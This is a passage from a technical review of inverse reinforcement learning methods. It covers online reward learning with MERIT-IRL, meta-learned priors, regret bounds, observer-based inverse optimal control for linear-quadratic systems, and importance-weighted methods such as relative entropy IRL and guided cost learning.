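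After each observation, MERIT-IRL takes one step on each level of the problem instead of solving either fully. It computes the soft Q-function of its current policy under its current reward and makes the new policy proportional to exp(Q). It then takes one plain gradient step on the reward, using the summed loss of all the pairs observed so far. This works only if the policy stays close to optimal for the current reward as the reward changes, so the reward steps shrink in proportion to 1/√(t+1). For a fixed reward, the proof guarantees that each policy step multiplies the error in Q by at most γ. With γ = 0.99, the error is guaranteed to halve every 69 steps, though policy iteration is often much faster than that.

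In *Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Diwan, Tateo and colleagues (2026) explain that fully solving the inner problem guarantees steady improvement but takes a lot of computation, while adversarial methods need less computation but are less stable. The paper proposes local policy updates that keep the guarantee.

### Completing the expert's trajectory

In the textbook gradient, the value terms along a complete trajectory cancel except at the starting state. If the trajectory has only reached time t, one more value is left over at the end:

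Σ γⁱ log π_θ(aᵢ|sᵢ) = Σ γⁱ r_θ(sᵢ,aᵢ) + γᵗ⁺¹V_θ(sₜ₊₁) − V_θ(s₀)

Both sums run from i = 0 to t. The equation is exact for deterministic dynamics and holds on average otherwise. As before, the gradient of each value term is the discounted sum of reward gradients that an agent following π_θ would accumulate from that state.

The learner estimates the two slopes with two rollouts of its policy. One starts from the expert's initial state, and the other starts from the expert's latest state and action to predict the rest of the expert's trajectory. The learner appends this prediction to the expert's steps so far and compares the result with the first rollout. This requires a simulator that can start from any state the expert reaches, and both rollouts must finish before the next observation arrives.

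A simpler method would compare only the expert's first t steps with the learner's first t steps. Liu and Zhu call this myopic because it treats the current step as the last one. More precisely, the equation above shows that this comparison leaves out V_θ(sₜ₊₁), so it doesn't follow the gradient of the likelihood, even for the actions already observed.

In the two-room world, suppose θ = 0 and the learner has just seen the expert leave A as its first action. The only feature is being in B. Both prefixes consist of one step in A, so comparing them gives a gradient of zero. With the completion, the expert is in B at the next step, and the learner predicts that it will be in B half the time after that. The expert's total is 0.9 + 0.5 × 8.1 = 4.95, against 4.5 for the learner's own trajectory. The gradient is 0.45, so θ increases.

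Here the prefix method would catch up one step later, because B is adjacent. If the goal is a hundred steps away, the method keeps assigning reward to places the expert has already passed through and has no direct way to assign it to the place the expert is going.

Completing the expert's trajectory with the learner's own predictions adds noise to the gradient but doesn't bias it. In this example, 4.05 of the 4.95 on the expert's side is the learner's prediction, so the learner is mostly comparing its own behaviour with itself. With one rollout on each side, the difference has a standard deviation of about 1.4 around its mean of 0.45, so the first update moves the reward in the wrong direction more than a third of the time. With γ = 0.99, the standard deviation is about ten times the mean. The expert's own steps then make up 1% of the discounted weight of the spliced trajectory after one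 observation, half after 69 and 90% after 230. Until then, the learner depends heavily on how it was initialized.

### A prior from related tasks

Liu and Zhu learn the starting point, θ̄, by what they call meta-regularisation, using a set of tasks that share states, actions, dynamics and a discount factor but have different rewards. For each task, the learner fits a reward to a single trajectory, with the penalty for moving away from θ̄. It then measures how well the fitted reward predicts many other trajectories by the same expert, and adjusts θ̄ to improve these predictions across all the tasks. This makes θ̄ the starting point from which fitting to a single trajectory works best, rather than an average of the rewards.

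Adjusting θ̄ requires computing how the fitted reward changes with it, which depends on a matrix of second derivatives. Liu and Zhu drop one term of this matrix because estimating that term would take too many rollouts. Their convergence theorem for the prior bounds the resulting error only by a constant that exceeds the largest possible gradient, so the theorem guarantees very little.

The theorem also needs a large λ. With γ = 0.99 and reward gradients of length at most 1, Liu and Zhu's constants require λ to exceed 400 million. A penalty that large in the online loss would keep θ within a millionth of the prior, so the learner could learn almost nothing from the expert. Liu and Zhu don't report the λ they used, but it must have been far smaller, because the learner in their experiments improved.

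Unlike in most statistical methods, the prior's influence here doesn't fade as data accumulate, because each new observation adds its own share of the penalty, discounted by the same γᵗ as the likelihood. In the earlier two-room example, with θ̄ = 0 and λ = 0.1, the expected loss is lowest at θ = 1.27, while the reward that matches the expert has θ = 2.44. A learner at θ = 1.27 predicts the expert's preferred action with probability 0.76 instead of 0.9, however long it observes. The prior's lasting influence does no harm if the prior is close to the truth, but it causes a permanent error if the expert is unlike those in the related tasks.

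The prior also determines the parts of the reward that behaviour does not. The likelihood gradient has, on average, no component along a shaping term, so the learner keeps the prior's shaping. Liu and Zhu leave identifiability to future work.

### Cheetahs, shares and a walk to a target

In three of the test environments, a simulated robot in the MuJoCo physics simulator has to run at a target velocity. The true reward at each step is minus the gap between the actual and target velocities, and a trajectory lasts 1,000 steps. Liu and Zhu trained the prior on 50 related tasks with target velocities between 0 and 3, then tested on 10 tasks with targets between 1.5 and 2.0.

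The fourth environment simulates an investor trading 30 Dow Jones stocks at their actual 2021 prices over 252 trading days. The investor starts with $1,000, and the reward is the profit minus a penalty for buying stocks whose turbulence, a measure of price fluctuation, exceeds a personal threshold. The thresholds lie between 30 and 60 in the 50 related tasks and between 45 and 50 in the 10 test tasks.

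The table gives the mean return over the test tasks after the full trajectory. The two "prefix only" columns use the simpler comparison without the completion. "Hindsight" is a standard method that uses the same kind of prior and the whole trajectory from the start.

| Task | MERIT-IRL | No prior | Prefix only | Prefix only, no prior | Hindsight | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −214.63 | −386.78 | −548.22 | −765.27 | −208.74 | −181.51 |
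| Walker | −654.77 | −891.79 | −962.42 | −1,349.25 | −648.17 | −634.17 |
| Hopper | −476.72 | −669.88 | −691.03 | −1,112.06 | −455.70 | −421.74 |
| Shares | 386.70 | 256.81 | 192.49 | 72.33 | 390.30 | 403.15 |

By the end, removing the completion hurt performance more than removing the prior in all four environments. The prior helps partly by making learning faster. Liu and Zhu report that on HalfCheetah, MERIT-IRL came close to the expert after 400 steps, or 40% of the trajectory, while the version without the prior took more than 900. Their standard for "close" is loose, because the version without the prior still ended with more than twice the expert's loss. MERIT-IRL came close after 500 steps on Hopper, 600 steps on Walker, and 140 of the 252 trading days in the trading environment.

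At each step, the learner receives one more observation and takes one more gradient step on everything it has seen, and these results don't separate the two effects. If γ is 0.99 (Liu and Zhu don't give the value), an observation at step 400 has less than 2% of the weight of the first one, so much of the later improvement probably comes from the extra gradient steps. Running many updates on only the first 100 steps would show how much of the trajectory the learner needs.

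The experiments also lack a comparison with a policy trained fully on the prior's reward, with no updates from the test trajectory. The test targets start at the midpoint of the related range and cover a sixth of it, as do the investors' thresholds. A HalfCheetah that ignored the expert and ran at exactly 1.5 would average about −250, not far behind MERIT-IRL. The prior may not be that good by itself, since the prefix-only method started from the same prior and ended at −548, but the prefix updates may also have damaged a good prior.

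Liu and Zhu report no test on a task outside the range of the related tasks, such as a target velocity of 4, where the permanent pull towards θ̄ should do the most harm.

In the last experiment, a simulated gunman walks from a door to a target in 140 steps. After 40 steps, a map of the learned reward doesn't show where the target is. It shows the target's area roughly after 60 steps and precisely after 80. With 80 steps observed, the learned policy also reaches the target in every trial. The paper doesn't describe the related tasks used to learn the prior here, so it is hard to tell how much the first 80 steps contributed beyond the prior.

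### Regret when later steps count for less

For a neural-network reward, the loss can have many local minima, and finding the best fixed θ in hindsight, as ordinary regret requires, is intractable. Liu and Zhu use local regret instead, which measures how far each θₜ is from being a stationary point (one where the gradient is zero) of the average loss so far:

local regret = Σₜ ‖ (1/(t+1)) Σᵢ ∇Lᵢ(θₜ) ‖²

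The outer sum covers the first T steps and the inner sum runs from i = 0 to t. Liu and Zhu prove that MERIT-IRL's expected local regret grows no faster than √T log T. For linear rewards, they prove that its ordinary regret grows no faster than log T.

Both results look strong until one accounts for the factor γᵗ in each loss, which Liu and Zhu don't do when they interpret the theorems. Consider a learner that ignores the expert and keeps θ = θ̄ forever. If C is the largest possible length of the reward gradient, then ∇Lᵢ has length at most 2Cγⁱ/(1 − γ). The sum of these gradients never exceeds 2C/(1 − γ)², however long the trajectory. Dividing by t + 1, squaring and adding over all t gives

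local regret of the frozen learner ≤ (4C²/(1 − γ)⁴)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) ≈ 6.6C²/(1 − γ)⁴

This does not depend on T, whereas the bound from Liu and Zhu already exceeds 8C²/(1 − γ)⁴ at T = 1 and increases with T. So a learner that learns nothing satisfies the bound in their first theorem at every T.

The same thing happens with ordinary regret. In the two-room world, the undiscounted regret of a learner stuck at θ = 0 grows by 0.368 per step. Weighting step t by γᵗ keeps the total from exceeding 0.368/(1 − γ), which is 3.68 at γ = 0.9. A bound that grows with log T is eventually weaker than this constant.

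The proofs do contain an intermediate result that a frozen learner could not satisfy. It implies that the gradient of the expected loss on a state-action pair drawn from the expert's occupancy measure, without the factor γᵗ, approaches zero on average. This would guarantee learning, but it can't be true in general. With weights of γⁱ, even an endless trajectory is equivalent to only about (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) independent observations, or 199 at γ = 0.99. The learner settles on the reward that fits this limited sample, so the gradient of the expected loss does not approach zero. The error in the proof is that it averages over the observed pairs as if θₜ did not depend on them, although the learner computed θₜ from those pairs.

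Liu and Zhu's conference slides omit γᵗ from the loss, which would give every step equal weight and make sublinear regret meaningful. But the slides still use the update for the discounted loss. MERIT-IRL can use just two rollouts with that update because the value terms cancel, which happens only when the weights match the discount factor. An update for the equally weighted loss would leave a value term at every state the expert has visited, so the learner would need a rollout from each.

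### Correlated observations

Liu and Zhu present the dependence between observations as the main difficulty in their analysis. Standard proofs for stochastic gradient methods assume that data points are drawn independently, but each state in a trajectory depends on the previous state and action. Liu and Zhu therefore compare the expert's state distribution at time t with a fixed distribution, analyse the algorithm as if the data came from the fixed one, and add a correction for the gap. They assume that the gap shrinks geometrically for every policy, and state that this holds for any Markov chain with finitely many states.

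Ordinary ergodicity means that a chain forgets where it started and approaches a long-run distribution d. Liu and Zhu's assumption instead has the chain approach the discounted occupancy measure ρ, normalised to sum to one. This gives extra weight to early steps, so it doesn't forget the start. If P is the transition matrix under the policy and p₀ is the distribution of starting states, then

d = dP

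ρ = (1 − γ)p₀ + γρP

A chain can only approach a distribution that satisfies the first equation, so under the assumption ρ must equal d. Substituting d into the second equation gives p₀ = d. The assumption therefore holds only when the agent starts in its long-run distribution. For it to hold for every policy, a single starting distribution would have to be the long-run distribution of all of them, which ordinary ergodicity doesn't imply.

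The two rooms are a simple counterexample. The expert starts in A and is there with probability 0.1 at every later step, while the occupancy measure at γ = 0.9 gives A a weight of 0.19, so the gap stays at 0.09. This error does little damage to the local regret theorem, because discounting keeps the total correction finite whether or not the gap shrinks. But discounting also gives most of the data negligible weight, so the analysis largely avoids the problem of correlated data rather than solving it.

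### From streams of trajectories to interaction

MERIT-IRL grew out of work on streams of complete trajectories. In *Learning Multi-agent Behaviors from Distributed and Streaming Demonstrations*, Liu and Zhu (2023) consider several interacting experts and a group of learners who receive the demonstrations in sequence. The learners estimate the experts' rewards in an outer problem, and the experts' constraints and matching policies in an inner one. They work on both problems in a single loop, as in MERIT-IRL.

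Liu and Zhu prove that the learners reach agreement and that their average local regret over N iterations falls slightly more slowly than 1/√N. The total constraint violation can still grow, but more slowly than N. The analysis assumes independent data, which is more reasonable for separate trajectories than for the steps within one trajectory.

In both papers the learners only watch. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets the learner act alongside the expert, so its behaviour affects what the expert does. In one example, a car and a pedestrian cross the same junction with goals that are neither shared nor opposed. The learner knows its own reward but not the expert's.

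The BISIRL algorithm alternates between two problems. In the inner problem, the learner plays against the expert, collects trajectories and fits the expert's reward by maximum likelihood. In the outer problem, it adjusts its own side of the game to increase the reward it actually receives, accounting for how this change would affect the expert reward it infers. Calculating that effect again involves second derivatives, which BISIRL estimates by shifting all the parameters at once in a random direction, forwards and backwards, and comparing the results. The computation per update therefore grows in proportion to the length of the trajectory instead of its square.

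Mao and colleagues prove that the average squared gradient of BISIRL's outer problem falls at a rate of 1/√K over K iterations. Unlike MERIT-IRL's bound, this one is not made trivial by discounting across iterations. But BISIRL cannot update the reward partway through a trajectory, because each iteration requires a batch of complete trajectories.

In four simulated environments, BISIRL's final returns were within about 5% of those of two methods with extra information. One was given both true rewards, and the other learned from demonstrations based on both. On a navigation task with a robot and a human, BISIRL's learner scored −21.09, compared with −20.22 for the method given the true rewards and −54.20 for one that assumed the robot and human shared a goal.

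A higher score isn't always better in these comparisons. In a game where two agents try to keep an adversary from finding a target, the learner scored 13.09 with a conventional IRL method but only 5.03 with the method that knew the true rewards. Mao and colleagues computed both sides' policies from the learned rewards, so a learner can score well by playing against a poor model of its opponent. BISIRL's score of 4.84 is close to 5.03, which suggests that its model of the adversary was realistic, but the returns don't measure how well the learner would do against the real adversary.

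## Estimating a controller's cost function in real time

MERIT-IRL and BISIRL both need fresh rollouts for every update. One branch of control theory avoids rollouts by making much stronger assumptions about the expert, namely that it controls a known linear system and minimises a quadratic cost (a reward with the sign reversed). The conditions for optimal control are then linear in the cost's unknown weights, so every observed state and action gives the learner a few equations for those weights.

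Take a system with one state x and one control input u, where dx/dt = x + u. Left alone, x grows exponentially. The expert brings it to zero while minimising the total of qx² + ru² over all future time, without discounting. The best control is u = −kx for some constant gain k, and the lowest achievable cost from state x is sx². The Riccati equation, which is the Bellman equation for this kind of problem, links these numbers:

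2s − s²/r + q = 0, with k = s/r

Suppose the learner observes a gain of 3. Then s = 3r, the equation becomes 6r − 9r + q = 0, and q = 3r. An expert with q = 3 and r = 1 behaves exactly like one with q = 300 and r = 100, so the learner can recover only the ratio of state cost to control cost. It usually fixes the scale by setting r to 1. With a strictly optimal expert, the learner can recover even this ratio only because it assumes a cost with two unknown numbers.

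### Costs that differ by more than scale

With several states and inputs, the dynamics are dx/dt = Ax + Bu, the cost rate is xᵀQx + uᵀRu, and the expert's control is u = −Kx, where K is now a matrix. The lowest achievable cost from x is xᵀSx.

If two copies of the scalar system run side by side, both with an observed gain of 3, the learner can conclude that q₁ = 3r₁ and q₂ = 3r₂, but it can't determine the ratio of r₁ to r₂. The expert never has to trade one state off against the other, so its cost function may weight both equally or weight the second 100 times as heavily. The difference matters if the dynamics change, for example if the first input starts to push both states, so that dx₂/dt = x₂ + u₁ + u₂. Solving the Riccati equation again with equal weights gives a predicted response to one unit of x₂ of 0.68 units of the first input, compared with 16.2 units for the unequal weights.

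A single system can be ambiguous too. Consider a cart with position x₁ and velocity x₂, where the input sets the acceleration. Adding 2yx₁x₂ to the cost rate, for a constant y, changes the total cost by −y times the square of the starting position, because 2x₁x₂ is the rate of change of x₁². This change is the same for every controller that brings the cart to rest at zero, so the best controller stays the same. This is potential shaping in continuous time. A learner can rule out this ambiguity by assuming that Q is diagonal, but that assumption doesn't help with the two separate systems.

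More generally, with n states and m inputs, S and R together contain n(n+1)/2 + m(m+1)/2 numbers. The observed gain imposes nm linear conditions on them through RK = BᵀS, and Q then follows from the Riccati equation. For the cart, this leaves 3 + 1 − 2 = 2 free numbers, one for the scale and one for y. With more than one state, the cost can still vary by more than its scale unless the learner restricts Q or R. This holds at least when the true cost penalises every direction, because small changes then keep it valid.

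In *Nonuniqueness and Convergence to Equivalent Solutions in Observer-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Town, Morrison and Kamalapurkar (2022) call a cost an equivalent solution if it satisfies the Riccati equation and produces the expert's gain. They point out that systems made of separate parts are common in practice. The linearised motion of an aircraft, for example, splits into a longitudinal and a lateral part. *Inverse Optimal Control for Linear Quadratic Problem with Poisson Jumps* (2026) establishes a similar equivalence between costs for systems with random jumps.

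Other methods remove part of the ambiguity by convention. For example, *Data-Driven Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Linear Systems with Model Uncertainty* (2026) selects R and looks for a Q that reproduces the expert's gain. Such a Q doesn't exist for every R. If the two side-by-side systems have different gains and the chosen R contains a u₁u₂ term, RK isn't symmetric, so no Q can reproduce the expert's gain.

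### Two residuals and a stack of observations

In control theory, an observer is an algorithm that reconstructs a system's hidden state. It runs a copy of the system and corrects the copy whenever its output differs from the measured one. Self, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Online Observer-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat the unknown cost weights as extra hidden states that never change. Their observer estimates the physical state and the cost together, using two errors to correct the cost:

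control residual = 2(Ru + BᵀSx)

inverse Bellman error = 2xᵀS(Ax + Bu) + xᵀQx + uᵀRu

The control residual is zero if the observed input is the best response under the estimated cost. The inverse Bellman error adds the expert's current cost to the rate at which its future cost is changing, and for an optimal expert the two sum to zero.

In the scalar example, suppose the learner sees u = −3 at x = 1 and guesses s = 2 and q = 1, with r fixed at 1. The control residual is 2(−3 + 2) = −2, and the inverse Bellman error is −8 + 1 + 9 = 2. Both are zero at the correct values, s = 3 and q = 3. One observation is enough here because it gives two equations for the two unknowns, s and q.

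Larger problems need many observations. The learner keeps a fixed number of them in a "history stack" and writes their equations together as ΣW = c, where W lists the unknown entries of S, Q and R. The matrix Σ and the vector c depend only on the stored states, the stored inputs and the known dynamics. With Δ = c − ΣW as the combined residual, the original observer updates W by

dW/dt = k(ΣᵀΣ)⁻¹ΣᵀΔ

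where k is a positive constant. This inverse exists only if the equations have a single solution. Town and colleagues replace k(ΣᵀΣ)⁻¹ with any positive definite matrix, and in their experiments they use (ΣᵀΣ + εI)⁻¹ with a small ε. They call the result the regularised history stack observer.

The learner maintains two stacks. The first supplies the equations for the update while the second fills with new data at fixed intervals. Once the second stack is full, a new observation replaces an old one only if this lowers the condition number of ΣᵀΣ, the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest. A high condition number means that some combinations of weights hardly affect the equations. When the number is low enough and enough time has passed, the learner replaces the contents of the first stack with those of the second, then empties the second. This purges early entries, which contain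 poor estimates of the state.

The replacement rule seems to work badly in the problems the regularised version is meant for. If several costs fit the data perfectly, the smallest eigenvalue of ΣᵀΣ is zero, and adding εI raises it to ε whatever data the stack holds. The rule can then lower the condition number only by lowering the largest eigenvalue, which it can do by storing smaller, less informative states. In *Pilot Performance modeling via observer-based inverse reinforcement learning* (Town, Morrison and Kamalapurkar, 2023), stronger excitation typically lowered the condition number, which is hard to reconcile with this algebra. Town and colleagues also mention a safer rule, which selects data to maximise the smallest eigenvalues of the matrices in their data-richness conditions.

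### Why the residual vanishes but the cost may be wrong

The convergence proof uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity like energy that is zero at the desired state and positive elsewhere, and that never increases. Self and colleagues used the squared error in the weights. That error is not well defined when several sets of weights are equally good, so Town and colleagues use half the squared length of Δ.

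The update reduces this quantity whenever ΣᵀΔ is not zero. It can stall at a nonzero Δ only if ΣᵀΔ = 0, where no small change to the weights would reduce the residual. But if some set of weights satisfies all the equations, every Δ is a combination of the columns of Σ. The only such combination at right angles to all those columns is zero, so the residual must go to zero.

The argument assumes a fixed stack, and switching to a new one can make the residual jump. When the learner knows the state exactly, the analysis can handle these switches by using the distance from the current weights to any equivalent solution instead. Under the update with ε, this distance never grows, whichever stack is in use.

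The update also never moves the weights in a direction that leaves the equations unchanged. With exact states and rich enough data, the learner therefore ends at the equivalent solution nearest to its initial guess. In the side-by-side example, the second system's solutions all have the form s₂ = 3r₂ and q₂ = 3r₂. Starting with all three at 1 gives r₂ = 0.37, and starting with s₂ = 2, q₂ = 4 and r₂ = 6 gives r₂ = 1.26. Both results have zero residual and the correct gain, but neither indicates how much the expert cares about the second system.

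Some starting points lead to a cost that isn't a solution. From s₂ = −1, q₂ = −1 and r₂ = 1, the learner ends with r₂ = −0.26 and q₂ = −0.79. The gain is still 3 and both residuals are zero, but the cost is negative and has no minimum. In this example, this happens half the time if the initial weights are random with mean zero. The theorem by Town and colleagues requires only that the estimated R stays invertible, which doesn't exclude negative values. For a diagonal R, they offer a projection that keeps every diagonal entry above a chosen positive bound.

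In Town and colleagues' observer, ε affects only the speed of convergence. The observer reaches an exact fit for any ε, which they find surprising, whereas ridge regression uses ε to penalise large weights and so stops short of an exact fit. If λ is an eigenvalue of ΣᵀΣ, the matching part of the residual decays at the rate λ/(λ + ε). Large values of ε therefore slow convergence, an effect that the quadcopter paper reports but does not explain. With ε = 0.002, the error halves in 1.4 seconds in a direction with λ = 0.002, but takes 70 seconds to halve in one with λ = 0.00002.

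### Keeping the data informative

A good controller soon stops producing useful data because it drives x and u towards zero, where every cost satisfies both equations. The scalar expert turns dx/dt = x + u into dx/dt = −2x, so after two seconds x has fallen to 2% of its starting value. The inverse Bellman error depends on x², which has fallen to 0.03%.

Self and colleagues compared an observer that uses only the current observation with the version that uses a history stack. The first needs persistent excitation, meaning that the system must keep moving in informative ways, and the observer may become unstable if the movement stops. With a history stack, a finite period of informative data is enough to keep the error bounded. The error goes to zero only if informative data keep arriving, so that the learner can replace entries based on poor state estimates.

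Their original observer needs enough data to determine every weight. Town and colleagues replace this with three conditions that also work when the solution isn't unique:

- The stored states must span the whole state space. This determines the gain K.
- The products xxᵀ of the stored states must span all symmetric matrices, which takes at least n(n+1)/2 observations. This ensures that the estimate satisfies the Riccati equation everywhere and not just at the stored states.
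- At least one set of weights must satisfy all the stored equations. An optimal expert and accurate state estimates guarantee this.

The learner can check all three as it runs, but nobody can guarantee them in advance. Town and colleagues say they don't know how restrictive the condition on the products is. Their convergence theorem also requires the excitation to last long enough for several purges.

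If the expert's motion varies too little to estimate the cost function, an experimenter can add a known signal to the expert's input. The learner then subtracts this signal to recover the input the expert intended. The disturbed trajectory is no longer optimal, but the estimate is still valid because the equations require only the expert's preferred input at each state the system reaches.

The main simulation has three states, three inputs and 14 unknowns: six in S, six in Q and two in a diagonal R whose first entry is fixed. A change of coordinates splits the system into three separate scalar systems, dy/dt = y + u, dy/dt = 2y + u and dy/dt = 3y + u. The data can determine the ratio of state cost to control cost in each, but not the relative importance of the three, which leaves two numbers free. Town and colleagues added 20 sinusoids with random frequencies between 0.001 and 1 Hz. They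 used more sinusoids than unknowns by analogy with results for simpler estimation problems.

The excitation was essential because the state estimator was slow. The slowest part of its error took 10 seconds to fall by a factor of e, while the expert's own control shrank every state by that factor in half a second or less. Without the added signal, the state would have been almost a billion times smaller by the time the estimate had improved that much. (The three outputs in this test determine the three states exactly, so the learner could have calculated the state at once.)

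Over 300 seconds the residual converged to zero and the estimated gain approached the expert's, while Q and R settled at values substantially different from the true ones. The data met the richness conditions by the end of the run but not throughout it, so the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Offline ridge regression on all the recorded data failed to find an equivalent solution. The comparison may be unfair, since the full record includes the early, inaccurate state estimates that the observer discards.

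Town and colleagues then changed one entry of A from −0.2 to 1, which links the three parts, and the observer recovered the true cost. They call the solution unique, which holds only because the learner assumes a diagonal R. With an unrestricted R, the earlier count gives 6 + 6 − 9 = 3 free numbers, the scale and two others.

### Querying an estimate of the expert's controller

An outside observer can rarely add sinusoids to the expert's input. Self, Mahmud and colleagues (2020), in *Online inverse reinforcement learning with limited data*, generate the missing data instead. Their learner fits the expert's controller to the observed states and inputs, then uses the fitted controller to predict the expert's input at arbitrary states the expert never visited. It adds these state-input pairs to the history stack as if it had observed them. At the same time, it estimates unknown parameters of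 the dynamics and removes pairs that were computed from poor early estimates.

This helps when the controller is easier to learn than the cost. For a linear expert with 12 states, 12 independent observations determine the gain exactly, while satisfying the condition on the products xxᵀ takes at least 78.

In the simulation, an agent with two states and one input tracks a moving target. By the time the learner had purged its poor estimates of the dynamics, the tracking error was close to zero, and without queries the cost estimates barely changed. With queries at random states between −1 and 1, they converged to the true values. As with the cart, the learner could recover the true cost only because it assumed that Q was diagonal. Self, Abudia and colleagues develop a similar approach for linear and nonlinear systems, based on the estimated controller, in *Model-based inverse reinforcement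 learning for deterministic systems*.

The queries turn an assumption about the form of the expert's controller into data, without adding information about the expert. Suppose the expert in the scalar system has r = 1 but a state cost of 3x² + x⁴. Its best control is u = −x − x√(4 + x²), which at x = 0.1 is −0.30025. A learner that sees only states this small and assumes a linear controller will fit a gain of almost exactly 3. At x = 2, the fitted controller returns −6, while the expert would choose −7.66. The data generated by the fitted controller fit a purely quadratic cost perfectly, so a low residual does not reveal the error. A limit on the expert's motors would cause the same problem. Self and colleagues note that earlier methods avoided this risk by assuming that the learner knew the controller or could query the expert directly.

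### Noise, flight tests and nonlinear systems

All these proofs assume noise-free measurements. Because the method is an observer, an engineer can replace its gains with those of a Kalman filter, which weighs each measurement by its reliability. Self and colleagues tested this over 50 simulated runs per noise level, with noise on both the output and the input. The table gives the sum of the final errors in five weights, each as a fraction of its true value. "Concurrent learning" is the kind of update the limited-data method uses.

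| Standard deviation of noise | Concurrent learning | History stack, increasing gain | History stack, Kalman gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00007 | 0.00008 | below 10⁻¹³ |
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 2.03 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| 1.0 | 5.52 | 1.47 | 1.41 |

At the highest noise level, even the best method has an average error of 28% per weight. The excitation was also very strong, with its largest component alone moving the measured output by about 11 units in each direction. Town and colleagues found that Kalman gains reduced the regularised observer's error in the estimated feedback gain. They left a proof for noisy data to future work.

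The quadcopter study used 13 flights of a real drone, each lasting 200 seconds. A computer acted as the pilot, using an optimal linear controller to tell the drone's autopilot how fast to move. The problem had 85 unknowns, even though the learner knew which entries of Q and R were nonzero, and the excitation used 75 sinusoids per input. The average error in the gain was 2.7 × 10⁻⁸, but the recovered cost differed in every flight and depended on the initial guess. The original observer diverged.

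This was a much easier test of robustness than it sounds. The learner recorded the pilot's command, which the pilot calculated as −K times the state, before the excitation was added. The learner also calculated how the state was changing from the linear model, not from the measured motion. The stored equations therefore hold exactly for any list of states, even if the drone flies quite differently from the model. The flights show that a hovering drone with added excitation visits a rich enough set of states. They don't test the method with a pilot whose commands only roughly follow a linear rule, and Town and colleagues say that experiments with human pilots are still needed.

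More recent work relaxes some of these assumptions. Lian, Xue and Nguyen (2025), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning Control with Unknown States*, infer quadratic weights from inputs and outputs without measuring the state. *A Convex Optimization Approach to Model-Free Inverse Optimal Control with Provable Convergence* (2025) doesn't require known dynamics, and it returns the closest linear-quadratic approximation when the expert isn't exactly optimal. Its justification for the excitation assumption is that random disturbances keep real systems moving. That is reasonable for gusts of wind, which push a drone into new states, but not for measurement errors, which corrupt the equations.

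For nonlinear systems, *Data-Driven Inverse Optimal Control for Continuous-Time Nonlinear Systems* (2025) integrates the Bellman equation over a short interval. The drop in the value function between two moments must equal the cost the expert incurred between them, so this step needs no model of the dynamics. After estimating the control cost and the value function, the learner finds the state cost by least squares from a history stack. If an unmeasured gust also changes the value during the interval, the learner attributes that change to the cost.

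The learner still has to choose the features of the state cost in advance. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises online methods based on the Bellman equation for this reason, describing them as generally limited to simple parameter estimation with partial knowledge of the expert's cost.

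## Reweighting samples from other policies: guided cost learning and its online version

An algorithm that learns a neural-network reward for a robot arm can't rely on the assumptions of the control methods, so it has to estimate the policy term of the gradient from trajectories. These trajectories often come from a policy other than the one in that term, and importance weights correct for the difference.

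### The sum over every trajectory

Let R(τ) be the total reward of a trajectory τ. When actions have certain outcomes, the maximum-entropy model gives each trajectory the probability

P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(R(τ)) over all possible trajectories. Without Z, the learner could make the demonstrations look more likely by raising the reward of everything. With Z, a demonstration becomes more likely only if its reward rises relative to the alternatives. The log of Z is the soft value of the starting state, and its gradient is the policy term.

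In a small environment with known dynamics, the soft equations give Z without listing the trajectories. Listing them is infeasible even for modest problems, because five actions and 40 steps allow about 10²⁸ action sequences.

Importance sampling estimates Z from trajectories that some other policy produced. If that policy generates τ with probability q(τ), then Z is the average of exp(R(τ))/q(τ) over its trajectories. This ratio is the importance weight. It is large for a trajectory that the current reward favours and the sampling policy rarely produces. Dividing each weight by the sum of all the weights gives normalised weights w̄, and the gradient becomes

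(average of ∇R over the demonstrations) − Σⱼ w̄ⱼ ∇R(τⱼ)

When the reward changes, the learner only has to recompute the weights, so it can take many gradient steps on the same trajectories.

### Relative entropy IRL

*Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Boularias, Kober and Peters, 2011) used this idea to learn rewards without a model of the dynamics. The method looks for the trajectory distribution closest to a baseline policy's, among those that match the expert's average features within a tolerance. The solution multiplies the baseline's probability for each trajectory by exp(θ·f(τ)), where f(τ) is the vector of the trajectory's discounted feature totals.

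That probability includes the unknown dynamics, but so does the probability of the trajectory under the sampling policy. The two cancel, which leaves

w(τ) = [U(τ)/π(τ)] exp(θ·f(τ))

where U and π are the probabilities of the trajectory's actions under the baseline and sampling policies. The learner can calculate both. If both policies choose actions uniformly at random, the weight is just exp(θ·f(τ)).

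The drawback of this cancellation is that the formula reweights whole trajectories, so it treats lucky outcomes as choices, as the original maximum-entropy method does. Boularias and colleagues show that matching the features within tolerances εᵢ keeps the gap in expected return below Σεᵢ|θᵢ|. This bound also holds for the true weights if the reward is linear in the features. However, it applies to the reweighted distribution, and when outcomes are uncertain, there may be no policy that produces this distribution. The bound also does not limit the error in the recovered reward.

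The relative entropy method learned from ten demonstrations per task. On a simulated racetrack with 5,100 states, it learned a reward close to the true one, as did a model-based method that first learned the dynamics. On a 50 × 50 grid, the model-based method failed to learn the value of the goal, so a policy trained on its reward earned nothing on average. The relative entropy method learned a reward similar to the expert's using only ten random trajectories of 100 steps.

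That last result probably has more to do with the task than with the weights. A random walk of 100 steps ends about ten cells from its start on average, so ten such walks would usually all miss the goal in the corner. If the goal has its own feature, that feature's policy term is then zero whatever its reward weight, and every update raises the reward weight by the same amount. This produces a good policy on the grid, since the goal is the best place to be, but the samples put no upper limit on the goal's reward.

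In the third test, a simulated player had to swing a ball on a string into a cup. With 290 features, the learned reward led to success in every trial after 1,000 sampled trajectories.

### Guided cost learning

A fixed sampling policy stops being useful when random behaviour almost never resembles the task. *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) updates the sampling policy as the learned reward changes. It represents the cost c as a neural network and weights each sampled trajectory τ by exp(−c(τ))/q(τ). The best q for estimating Z is proportional to exp(−c(τ)), which is also the target distribution of a maximum-entropy policy for the current cost.

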